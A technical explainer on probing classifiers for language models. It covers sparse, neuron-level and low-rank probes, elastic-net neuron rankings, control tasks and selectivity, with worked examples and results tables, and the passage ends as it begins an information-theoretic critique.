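# Sparse, neuron-level and low-rank probes: does restricting a probe keep it from learning the concept itself?

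## What a probe is and why its capacity matters

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a neural network, most often a language model, to test whether they contain information about a property of the input, such as the part of speech of a word, the tense of a verb or the programming language of a file. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to studies of word embeddings and translation systems in 2015 and 2016. It has since become a standard way to study what language models represent.

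A probe is itself trained, so with enough adjustable weights it can learn to compute a property that the model never computed, and its score will look the same as if the model had. Researchers have restricted probes to a few neurons or a few directions, partly to address this problem and partly to find where in a network a property is represented. It is hard to tell whether either restriction keeps the probe from learning the concept itself.

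### Hidden states and the two meanings of "neuron"

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer then adds something to the vector at each position. The running sum goes by the name of residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is the hidden state, written h. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention carries information from one position to another; a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position alone. Leaving attention aside, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give the MLP's update in a form equivalent to this:

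h_new = h + W_out σ(W_in γ(h) + b_in) + b_out

First, γ rescales the hidden state, and W_in maps it to a vector that is usually several times longer. The nonlinearity σ then applies the same function to each coordinate separately. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Finally, W_out maps the result back to a vector of the same length as h. Each coordinate of σ(…) is one MLP unit.

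"Neuron" has two meanings in this literature. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) use the word for any single dimension of a vector representation, such as one coordinate of a hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues use it for an MLP unit just after the nonlinearity, and most work since 2023 follows them. In both senses a neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector, but whether it makes sense to expect a property in a single coordinate depends on which vector is meant.

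### Training and testing a linear probe

An experimenter starts with labelled text, say sentences in which linguists have tagged every word with its part of speech. She runs the text through the frozen model and stores the hidden state of each word at some layer, which gives pairs of a vector h and a label. A linear probe for these pairs consists of a matrix W, with one row per class and one column per coordinate of h, and a vector b of constants:

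p = softmax(Wh + b)

A linear probe gives each class a score, called a logit, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h plus a constant. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, so logits of 2, 1 and −2 become probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to raise the probability of the correct labels. The experimenter then measures accuracy on held-out sentences, which were not used in training. An MLP probe has one or more hidden layers between h and the output, so it can learn curved boundaries between classes, whereas a linear probe can learn only flat ones.

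Even a linear probe has many weights. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses a tagset of 45 parts of speech, so a linear probe on a hidden state of 1,000 coordinates would need 45,000 weights.

Researchers have taken a good score to mean that the representation is of high "quality", or that the property is "readable" or "extractable". Belinkov complains that these terms often come without definitions. A bad score, which researchers have taken to show that the property is absent, may just mean that the probe was not expressive enough, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Judging the inference from a good score takes more care.

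### Why accuracy alone settles little

The central worry, as Hewitt and Liang put it, is that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough labelled examples could learn any task from a lossless encoding of the input. "Lossless" means that different inputs always produce different representations, so the input can in principle be recovered. A word's part of speech can be computed from the sentence, so a strong enough probe could recover the sentence, work out the part of speech, and score very well whether or not the model had represented it. Such a probe could do equally well on the raw text, which nobody thinks represents parts of speech in any interesting sense.

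Losslessness was an assumption in 2019, but Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved it in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* for decoder-only transformers, the family that includes GPT models, under fairly mild assumptions. For two different prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states at the last token is a function of the model's weights. If the model's components are smooth, this function is real-analytic (near every point it equals a convergent power series), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different hidden states. Random initialisation therefore has probability zero of giving both prompts the same hidden state, and they prove that this remains true after any finite number of gradient-descent steps.

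The theorem fails if, for example, someone gives two vocabulary items identical embeddings by hand. It also doesn't cover models with non-smooth activation functions, or ELMo, the recurrent model that Hewitt and Liang probed. In a decoder-only model, the hidden state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so it determines the text up to that point but not the text after it. Within those limits, the first half of the conditional holds, and asking whether a layer contains the information is much less interesting, because every layer contains as much information as the text did.

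Two hidden states may differ in a way that a given probe cannot use. Which differences a probe can use depends on its capacity, meaning how many different labelings its family of probes can fit, regardless of what the representation contains. A yes/no linear probe on d coordinates, with a constant term, can fit every possible labeling of d + 1 points in general position, but it cannot do this for any set of d + 2 points. A probe on 1,000 coordinates can therefore fit arbitrary labels for 1,001 such points, while a probe on one coordinate chosen in advance can do so for only two. Searching through many coordinates for the best one restores some of the capacity.

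### Reading, memorising and building

A probe with a high score may have done any of three things, alone or mixed together.

The probe may have read a feature that the model represents. In the simplest case, a coordinate or fixed direction has high values for past-tense verbs and low values for other verbs, and the probe only has to find it. Most researchers who report a probing result hope they have found such a feature.

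A probe may have memorised labels word by word. A word's identity is usually easy to recover from its hidden state, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can learn separately that "the" is a determiner and "of" is a preposition. Testing on held-out sentences does not reveal this, because they consist mostly of words the probe saw in training. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks, in which each word type gets a random label, to measure how much a probe can memorise in this way.

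The probe may also have built the concept from simpler features. Hewitt and Liang conjecture that this happened in their own MLP probe, which tended to tag words such as "Systems" and "Operations" in company names as plural proper nouns when the correct tag was singular proper noun. They think the probe may have combined a marker of plurality with a marker of proper names. If so, the probe itself formed the category "plural proper noun", and the model supplied only the two markers. The simpler features need not be grammatical. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, raise the possibility that probes learn from the words next to the one they classify. For example, a hidden state that encodes "the previous word was *the*" gives the probe some evidence that the current word is a noun.

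A linear probe can build some concepts out of simpler features, though nonlinear probes are better at it. Suppose that one coordinate is 1 for plurals and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 for proper names and 0 otherwise. A linear probe that adds the two and outputs "yes" when the sum exceeds 1.5 has computed a conjunction. It cannot compute "one or the other but not both", because no single threshold on a weighted sum of the two coordinates gives that.

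Reading is also harder to distinguish from building than either is from memorising. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property "encoded in" a representation from one merely "computable from" it. This distinction is surely needed, but every probe computes something. A weighted sum over a thousand coordinates counts as reading if one believes that models store concepts as directions, but otherwise looks more like building. Restricting the probe is an attempt to set a definite boundary between the two.

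### Sparsity and rank on four coordinates

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most k non-zero weights, so it reads at most k neurons. Researchers typically use it for yes/no questions, where W has a single row. A low-rank probe is a linear probe whose W has rank at most r, so it reads at most r directions. Hewitt and Liang impose this limit by writing W as a product LR, where R reduces the hidden state to r numbers and L computes all the logits from them.

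An invented example shows how the two can differ. Suppose an activation has four coordinates. The first holds the tense of a verb (2 for past, 0 for present, −2 for future), the second holds the kind of sentence (6 for a question, −6 for a statement), and the other two are zero. The last column of the table gives the same activations after a rotation that replaces h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄ with ½(h₁+h₂+h₃+h₄), ½(h₁−h₂+h₃−h₄), ½(h₁+h₂−h₃−h₄) and ½(h₁−h₂−h₃+h₄). The rotation preserves all lengths and angles.

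| Tense | Sentence | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| past | question | (2, 6, 0, 0) | (4, −2, 4, −2) |
| past | statement | (2, −6, 0, 0) | (−2, 4, −2, 4) |
| present | question | (0, 6, 0, 0) | (3, −3, 3, −3) |
| present | statement | (0, −6, 0, 0) | (−3, 3, −3, 3) |
| future | question | (−2, 6, 0, 0) | (2, −4, 2, −4) |
| future | statement | (−2, −6, 0, 0) | (−4, 2, −4, 2) |

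A dense (unrestricted) probe has twelve weights for the three tenses and separates them easily. It can also fit labelings that have little to do with tense. For example, the logits −h₁, h₂/6 and −h₂/6 correctly sort all six rows into the classes "future", "any other question" and "any other statement".

A rank-1 probe classifies each activation into one of the three classes using a single number. For tense, h₁ is enough. With logits h₁, 1 and −h₁, a past-tense verb gets (2, 1, −2), a present-tense verb (0, 1, 0) and a future-tense verb (−2, 1, 2), and the highest logit is correct each time. A rank-1 probe can't fit the mixed labeling, because it projects all the activations onto a line and gives each class one stretch of it, and no line puts that labeling's three groups into separate stretches. The rank limit therefore reduces the probe's capacity without reducing its accuracy on tense.

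A 1-sparse probe for the question "is it past?" can use the score h₁ − 1, which is positive in the two past-tense rows and negative in the other four.

In the rotated axes, the 1-sparse probe fails. On the first rotated coordinate, the past-tense verbs have values 4 and −2, and verbs in other tenses have values 3 and 2, which lie between them. Any threshold that includes both past-tense verbs therefore includes verbs in other tenses too. The other three coordinates have the same problem. A 2-sparse probe succeeds because the first two rotated coordinates add up to the old h₁, so detecting the property now takes two neurons instead of one.

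The rank-1 probe can still compute h₁ as half the sum of the four rotated coordinates, so it returns the same logits as before. In general, if a rotation Q changes the activation from h to Qh, a probe with weights WQᵀ gives the original output, because WQᵀQh = Wh. Multiplying W by the invertible matrix Qᵀ preserves its rank but generally changes which entries are zero, so sparsity depends on the choice of axes and rank does not.

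Each restriction therefore has its own weakness. For a yes/no question, W has only one row, so its rank is already at most 1 and a rank limit restricts nothing. The probe can still learn the conjunction of "plural" and "proper name", or any other weighted sum. A 1-sparse probe cannot add two markers that sit in separate neurons, but it may miss a property that the model represents well along a direction that combines several neurons.

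How serious that last failure is depends on whether the model's computation depends on the choice of axes. In an MLP it does, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU turns (2, −6, 0, 0) into (2, 0, 0, 0), but rotating first, applying ReLU and rotating back gives (4, −4, 0, 0). Coordinates singled out by the architecture in this way are called a privileged basis, and Gurnee and colleagues probe MLP units for this reason. Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream, so they see no reason, apart from quirks of optimisation, to expect a feature there to line up with a coordinate. A neuron in the older sense of the word may therefore look uninformative only because of the choice of axes.

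Privileged axes do not guarantee one feature per neuron either. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but so does the rotation in the table, where every coordinate mixes tense with sentence type even though there are four dimensions for only two features.

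## Ranking neurons by the weights of a probe, 2018–2020

Early neuron-level probes were meant mainly to find where a network encodes a linguistic property. Most probing studies before 2018 had tested whole vectors, so they did not show which coordinates the probe relied on. Dalvi and colleagues proposed using the probe's weights to identify those coordinates, and called their method linguistic correlation analysis.

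### From activations to a ranking

The experimenter stores activations and labels as for any linear probe, and then fits the probe (a logistic regression) by minimising

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P_θ(lᵢ | xᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

Here θ contains one weight for every pair of neuron and label. The first term is small when the probe gives a high probability to the correct label lᵢ of each word xᵢ. The other two terms penalise large weights. ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values (L1), ‖θ‖₂² is the sum of their squares (L2), and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty. Statisticians call this combination of penalties the elastic net.

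After training the probe, the researcher sorts each label's weights by absolute value, since a strongly negative weight affects the prediction as much as a strongly positive one. This gives one ranking of neurons per label. Ranking neurons for a whole task, such as part-of-speech tagging, requires merging these lists. Dalvi and colleagues merge them using weight mass, the sum of a label's absolute weights. Their algorithm starts with a small percentage p and collects, for each label, the top neurons that make up p per cent of its mass. It then raises p in steps to 100, appending any new neurons at each step.

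An invented probe with three labels and five neurons shows the merging at work. The absolute weights in each row add up to 10.

| Label | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| determiner | 0.1 | 8 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| noun | 3 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| verb | −4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Suppose that p rises in steps of 10 and that each label contributes the fewest neurons that reach p. At p = 10, determiners contribute neuron 2, while nouns and verbs both contribute neuron 1, so neurons 1 and 2 tie for first. Neuron 3 enters at p = 40 because neuron 1 holds only 30% of the noun mass. Neuron 5 enters at p = 50 to reach the threshold for verbs, and neuron 4 enters at p = 60 as the third neuron for nouns. The final order is 1 and 2, then 3, 5 and 4. Adding up each column's absolute weights would have put neuron 3 last, with a total of 4, but the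 merging moves it up because it is the second-best neuron for nouns.

### Why the penalty has two terms

L1 pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight already is, so a weight ends at zero unless its neuron reduces the error enough to offset that force. L2 pushes in proportion to the weight's size, so it shrinks large weights a lot and small ones very little, and it leaves hardly any at exactly zero. For ordinary regression with uncorrelated inputs, *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) shows that the two penalties together change a weight of size w to (w − λ₁/2)/(1 + λ₂), or to zero if w is below λ₁/2. With λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1, a weight of 3 shrinks to 1 and a weight of 0.8 becomes zero.

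L1 alone would be enough if neurons were uncorrelated. Suppose two neurons always have the same value and the best prediction needs a total weight of 2 on the pair. The L1 penalty is the same whether all the weight is on one neuron (2 + 0) or split evenly (1 + 1). Zou and Hastie note that among highly correlated variables L1 tends to keep one, chosen arbitrarily. This doesn't hurt prediction, but a neuron could be missing from the ranking only because a near-copy took its place. The L2 penalty is 4 when one neuron has all the weight and 2 when the weight is split evenly, so adding it gives the even split the lowest total penalty.

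Zou and Hastie prove that if two inputs have correlation ρ below 1 and their weights have the same sign, the weights can differ by at most an amount proportional to √(2(1−ρ))/λ₂, where λ₂ is the strength of the L2 penalty. The bound loosens as λ₂ falls, so a very weak penalty does little to guarantee that similar but not identical neurons share weight.

Dalvi and colleagues used very weak penalties, setting both λ₁ and λ₂ to 10⁻⁵ in all their experiments. They chose this value after trying a grid of values on English part-of-speech tagging, where it gave 93.40% accuracy, compared with 94.01% without any penalty. Raising λ₁ to 10⁻⁴ reduced accuracy to about 91%, 10⁻³ to about 83% and 10⁻² to less than 48%. The probe they used to rank neurons is therefore barely sparse. Its penalty only weakly discourages the use of weights, whereas a k-sparse probe has a hard limit on how many it may use.

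L1 seems to affect the ranking more than L2, at least when the penalties are stronger. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) set both penalties to 0.01 in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* and ranked neurons in BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. The elastic net shared up to 64% of its top neurons with L1 alone, while L2 alone shared at most 29% with any other method.

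### Masking and retraining

Dalvi and colleagues tested their rankings on two LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text word by word. One was a translation system's encoder, which processes each sentence in both directions and has 2,000 neurons. The other was a language model that processes text from left to right. Besides parts of speech, they probed for semantic tags, which mark a word as, for example, a location or an event.

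They used two tests. In masking, they kept the trained probe's weights but set all activations outside a chosen group of neurons to zero in the test data. In retraining, they fit a new probe on only the chosen group. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the top and bottom tenth of the ranking.

| Network and task | All neurons | Masking, top 10% | Masking, bottom 10% | Retraining, top 10% | Retraining, bottom 10% |
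|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English part of speech | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Translation, English semantic tags | 90.1 | 51.5 | 16.3 | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| Language model, English part of speech | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
| Language model, German part of speech | 92.3 | 39.7 | 16.7 | 87.2 | 41.7 |

Masking shows that the ranking correctly describes the trained probe. On English parts of speech in the translation model, the probe reached 69.8% accuracy with all but the top tenth of neurons masked, and 15.8% with all but the bottom tenth masked. Masking also confirms that the probe is not sparse. Keeping only the top tenth lowered its accuracy by almost 24 points, while a probe that relied on a tenth of the neurons would have lost very little. Even with the top fifth kept, it reached only 84.1%.

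After retraining, the gap shrinks to 89.1% against 80.6%. The worst-ranked 200 neurons were nearly useless to the old probe, yet a new probe trained on them alone does well. An informative neuron can therefore rank low because the old probe relied little on it, perhaps because other neurons already supplied the same information. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across the network, with more of it in the top neurons.

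But the probe may also have memorised words. The baseline was a lookup table that gives each known word its most frequent tag and unknown words the most frequent tag overall. It scored 91.6% on English parts of speech. The probe on all neurons of the translation model beat it by only 1.9 points, and the retrained probe reached only 91.2% even with the top fifth of neurons. The 80.6% accuracy from the bottom tenth could therefore come from neurons that roughly encode which word is present. The semantic tags give somewhat better evidence, because the retrained probe beat the lookup table's 84.2% with the top tenth of neurons alone.

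The order of the ranking matters more in the language model than in the translation model. Averaged over all properties, retraining on the top tenth of neurons rather than the bottom tenth gained 25.5 points in the language model and 12.8 in the translation model. Dalvi and colleagues suspect that the translation model spreads its information across more neurons, but they concede that the gap could arise because one model reads in one direction and the other in both.

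They also removed neurons from the translation model itself and measured the quality of its translations. They compared the part-of-speech ranking with a second ranking, which needs no labels and puts first the neurons that correlate most strongly with some neuron in a separately trained model. Removing neurons in the part-of-speech order did less damage than removing them in the second order, so the neurons most useful to a part-of-speech probe are evidently not the ones translation depends on most.

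### Focused and distributed properties

The same weights can be used to measure how widely the network spreads a property, by counting the neurons needed to make up a fixed share of a label's weight mass. In the invented example, reaching 75% of the mass takes one neuron for determiners and three for nouns. Dalvi and colleagues set the share at 25%. In the translation models, nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen neurons, sentence-final punctuation and adverbs such as "when" needed fewer than ten, and the names of months needed just a couple.

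Some neurons look specialised. Nine of the ten words that most activate neuron 1925 of the English–French model are names of months, and the other is "presidential". Neuron 1902 has large positive values for third-person present verbs such as "supports" and large negative values for past-tense verbs.

Later work also finds that closed classes are concentrated in a few neurons while open classes are distributed across many. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, attribute this to the greater variety of contexts in which open-class words occur. The pattern could also arise if the probe merely identified words, since it would have to recognise only twelve words to find the months but thousands to find the nouns. The number of neurons alone therefore cannot show that the network treats the two categories differently.

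### Minimal sets in pretrained models

Two years later, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the method to four larger networks: the recurrent model ELMo, its transformer version T-ELMo, and the transformers BERT and XLNet. They joined the outputs of all layers into one vector per word, with 9,984 coordinates for BERT and XLNet, and called each coordinate a neuron. In the transformers, these neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, so the number needed to predict a property may depend partly on an arbitrary choice of axes.

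They also automated the choice of penalties, by searching for the pair (λ₁, λ₂) with the highest score

S = ½(A_t − A_b) − ½(A_z − A_l)

A_t and A_b are the accuracies when all neurons are masked except the top fifth and the bottom fifth, respectively. A_z and A_l are the accuracies without and with the penalties. A penalty that lowers accuracy by two points still raises the score if it widens the gap between top and bottom by more than two points. The search mostly resulted in much stronger penalties than those of 2018. For parts of speech in BERT, λ₁ was 0.001 and λ₂ was 0.01.

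A large gap between top and bottom neurons is weak evidence that the ranking is good, because the search selected for that gap. Comparing the top fifth of neurons with a random fifth is more informative. When all other neurons were masked, the probe for parts of speech in BERT scored 90.2% with the top fifth and 28.5% with a random fifth. On the hardest task the scores were 75.1% and 71.1%, so the ranking there was hardly better than a random choice.

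That task was CCG supertagging, which gives each word one of 1,272 labels describing how it combines with its neighbours. The other tasks were part-of-speech tagging (44 labels), semantic tagging (73) and chunking (22), which marks the phrases of a sentence. For each task, Durrani and colleagues retrained the probe on the best-ranked neurons, adding 1% of the network's neurons at a time, until its accuracy was within half a percentage point of that of the probe trained on all neurons. The table shows how many neurons this took, with the share of the network in brackets.

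| Task | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic tags | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Chunking | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

Syntactic tasks needed more neurons than word-level ones in every model. Allowing a loss of two points instead of half a point reduced the part-of-speech sets to between 153 and 250 neurons. XLNet used far fewer neurons per label than the other models but a similar number in total, which suggests that its labels share fewer neurons.

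"Minimal" here means the fewest neurons that suffice when taken in order from the top of one ranking. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad report that many different subsets of neurons in a network carry the same information, so the neurons a probe selects need not be the only ones that carry it. Earlier researchers had probed T-ELMo layer by layer and found its first three layers almost equally good for parts of speech. The single probe over all layers drew mostly on layer 1, which Durrani and colleagues consider a sharper analysis. It may be, but the L1 penalty tends to select only some of a group of near-equivalent neurons, which could account for some of the sharpness.

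### How much capacity was left

Durrani and colleagues used Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which have random labels, to test whether their probes memorised words. Selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, rose in every model and task when they restricted the probe to the selected neurons. The last two columns below show the control accuracy for part-of-speech tagging, calculated by subtracting selectivity from the real accuracy.

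| Model | Selectivity, all neurons | Selectivity, selected neurons | Control accuracy, all neurons | Control accuracy, selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 14.5 | 31.7 | 81.6 | 64.2 |
| XLNet | 23.5 | 31.8 | 72.6 | 64.7 |
| T-ELMo | 22.7 | 37.3 | 73.7 | 58.8 |
| ELMo | 19.8 | 38.5 | 76.7 | 57.7 |

Durrani and colleagues take the higher selectivity as a sign that the probe memorises less and that they chose the neurons well. It does show less memorisation, but it doesn't show that the choice was good, because cutting the inputs from 9,984 to 400 would make memorising harder whichever 400 they kept. The probe can also still memorise a good deal. With 400 BERT neurons, it gives the correct random label to 64% of words, and on CCG supertagging, with 1,500 neurons, the control accuracy is 77%.

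These figures are less surprising given how many weights the probes have. A part-of-speech probe on 400 neurons has 17,600 weights. For any single tag, it can fit arbitrary yes/no labels to 401 points in general position, and a few hundred frequent words make up a large part of ordinary text.

Fan and colleagues show that the choice of neurons may matter little once there are enough of them. They trained probes to recognise one part of speech at a time, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so guessing would give 50%. Probes using 30 neurons picked at random from the 768 in a BERT layer averaged 81% accuracy, and those using 100 averaged 92%. With the best ranking, the figures were 95% and 98%. Fan and colleagues attribute the success of random neurons to the probe's capacity to memorise, but random neurons would also succeed if BERT stores parts of speech redundantly.

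*How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi, 2021) helps a little with this ambiguity. It compared probes on the top and bottom 5% of neurons before and after fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a particular task. Before fine-tuning, probes on the bottom 5% labelled parts of speech with 94.9% accuracy in BERT and 91.2% in XLNet. After fine-tuning on question answering, accuracy was still 94.6% in BERT but had dropped to 10.3% in XLNet, where probes on the top 5% still reached 94.7%. The probes all had about 500 inputs and therefore the same capacity, so the drop must come from a change in the activations. The earlier 91.2% therefore depended on information in those neurons, which may have been the part of speech or only enough of the word's identity for a probe to memorise labels.

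How the experimenters chose the number of neurons also limits what these small sets can show about memorisation. They added neurons until the restricted probe was nearly as accurate as the unrestricted one. If the unrestricted probe owed some of its accuracy to memorised words, the restricted probe had to recover almost all of that accuracy before the search stopped.

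## Control tasks, rank limits and the dispute over simple probes, 2019–2022

Durrani and colleagues took their control tasks from Hewitt and Liang, who had used them to compare several ways of restricting a probe, including limiting its rank. Within a year, other researchers objected that restricting a probe only makes it worse at measuring.

### Random labels for words

A control task keeps the text and label set of a real task but changes which label each word gets. For part-of-speech tagging, the experimenter draws one random tag for each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) and gives it to every occurrence. Hewitt and Liang draw the tags at the frequencies they have in the real data. The random tag is unrelated to the word's grammar, meaning or context, so to predict it, a probe must identify the word and have memorised its tag during training.

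Suppose that the training text consists of "they run the shop" and "the run ended".

| Word | Real tag in "they run the shop" | Real tag in "the run ended" | Random tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| they | pronoun | – | adjective |
| run | verb | noun | preposition |
| the | determiner | determiner | noun |
| shop | noun | – | verb |
| ended | – | verb | noun |

In the real task, "run" can have either of two tags, so the probe needs information in the hidden state that distinguishes the two uses. The control task always tags "run" as a preposition.

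The test sentence is "dogs run the shop", in which "dogs" does not appear in the training data. A probe that reads parts of speech from the hidden states can tag all four words correctly. On the control task, a probe that has memorized every training word gets "run", "the" and "shop" right but can only guess at "dogs", so it scores 75% if it guesses wrong. A probe that can memorize only "the" scores 25% if it guesses the other three words wrong.

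Selectivity is the accuracy of a probe trained on the real tags minus the accuracy of a second probe of the same design trained on the control task. If both designs in the example score 100% on the real tags, their selectivities are 25 and 75 points. High selectivity suggests that the probe relied on something other than memorised words, because a probe of that design can memorise few of them.

A highly selective probe may still have built the category it detects. For example, combining a marker of plurality with a marker of proper names helps a probe find plural proper nouns but doesn't help it predict random tags, so a probe that does this can be highly selective. Control tasks measure memorisation and give no direct evidence of whether the probe built the category itself.

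### Rank 10 instead of rank 45

Hewitt and Liang probed the first of ELMo's two LSTM layers on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences parsed by linguists, with 45 part-of-speech tags and 39,832 training sentences. They limited the rank of a linear probe to r by training two matrices, L and R, whose product is the weight matrix W = LR. L has 45 rows and r columns, and R has r rows and one column per coordinate of the hidden state. They tried ranks of 2, 4, 10 and 45. A rank of 45 imposes no limit, because W has only 45 rows. For MLP probes, they instead reduced the number of hidden units, starting from 1,000.

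The table shows accuracies in per cent for probes with one hidden layer (MLP-1), two hidden layers (MLP-2) or none.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, unrestricted | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP-1, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP-1, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP-2, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
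| MLP-2, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

All six probes score within 0.3 points of each other on the real tags, but their accuracy on the random tags ranges from 64% to 93%. Most of the large probes' capacity to memorise therefore adds almost nothing to their part-of-speech accuracy. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes with the usual settings are far larger than they need to be.

Limiting the probe to rank 10 removes about 77% of its degrees of freedom, but the probe keeps nine tenths of its accuracy on random tags, which it can only memorise. ELMo's hidden state has 1,024 coordinates, the input size that Voita and Titov (2020) give for their ELMo probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. The unrestricted W therefore has 45 × 1,024 = 46,080 weights. At rank 10, R has 10,240 weights and L has 450, but 100 of these 10,690 are redundant, because multiplying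 L by an invertible 10 × 10 matrix and R by its inverse leaves W unchanged. That leaves 10,590 degrees of freedom, which matches the general formula r(45 + 1,024 − r) for a 45 × 1,024 matrix of rank r.

It keeps so much because R can still read every coordinate, whereas a k-sparse probe would have to ignore most of them. The rank limits how much the 45 tags' weightings can differ from each other. Even rank 1 leaves a surprising capacity to memorise, at least in principle. Take 1,024 words with one hidden state each, and suppose that these vectors are linearly independent, so none is a weighted sum of the others. Number the tags from 1 to 45. There is then a single weighted sum x of the coordinates that equals 1 for every word with random tag 1, 2 for every word with random tag 2, and so on. Give tag c the logit

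2cx − c² = x² − (x − c)²

This is highest when c equals x, so the probe labels all 1,024 words correctly even though its weight matrix has rank 1. In real text, a word's hidden state varies with its context, and training may not find such a solution. Still, counting parameters overstates how much a rank limit reduces capacity.

Parameters also explain little of the difference between linear probes and MLPs. An MLP-1 with 10 hidden units has the same 10,690 weights as the factorised rank-10 probe, plus ten constants. It differs only in applying a ReLU to the ten numbers in the middle, but it gets 80.6% of the random tags right instead of 64.0%. It even memorises more than the unrestricted linear probe, which has four times as many weights. (Hewitt and Liang mostly give the size of this MLP as 10, but one passage has 45, in which case the comparison would not be so close.)

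### Other limits, and a harder task

Hewitt and Liang found that two restrictions other than rank also gave high accuracy and high selectivity on parts of speech. One was weight decay, an L2 penalty on the probe's weights. The other was cutting the training set to 4,000 or 400 sentences, on the idea that a probe can learn a general rule from fewer examples than it needs to memorise a vocabulary. Both methods required some searching to find a good setting.

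Dropout, the most popular restriction at the time, sets a random share of a probe's inputs or hidden units to zero during training. A 40% share lowered selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1 for MLP-1 and from 4.2 to 3.4 for MLP-2, but raised it from 26.0 to 29.8 for the linear probe. Experimenters normally use methods like dropout to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. A narrow gap does not show that a probe has memorised little, because memorising words also improves accuracy on held-out text.

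The second task was to find each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically, as a subject depends on its verb. The control version randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The simplest probe for this task was bilinear. It scored each candidate head j for word i as hⱼᵀAhᵢ, where A is a weight matrix.

| Probe | Restriction | Real heads | Random heads | Selectivity |
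|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | none | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear | 40% dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Bilinear | weight decay | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP-1 | none | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP-1 | 40% dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| MLP-1 | weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP-2 | none | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| MLP-2 | 40% dropout | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| MLP-2 | 50 hidden units | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

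These figures come from Hewitt and Liang's table, but in their text they attribute the selectivity of 16.7 to the unrestricted bilinear probe. They also write that their hand-chosen settings were more selective than dropout in all cases, yet in the table dropout gave the bilinear probe more than twice the selectivity of the chosen setting. Their warning about dropout therefore holds for MLPs on part-of-speech tagging but not for probes in general.

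Using a simpler probe lowers accuracy on this task. The most accurate probe beats the most selective one by 4.3 points, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear function may be unable to extract some information about syntax. In such cases they would consider an MLP with its settings tuned for selectivity. The low selectivities in the table are also partly due to the control task, since three rules are easier to learn than 45 tags, so selectivities from different tasks are not comparable.

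### The case for the best probe available

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe ought to be simple. They start from what probing is supposed to find out, namely how much a representation reveals about a property. The standard measure of this is the mutual information between the label T and the representation R:

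I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

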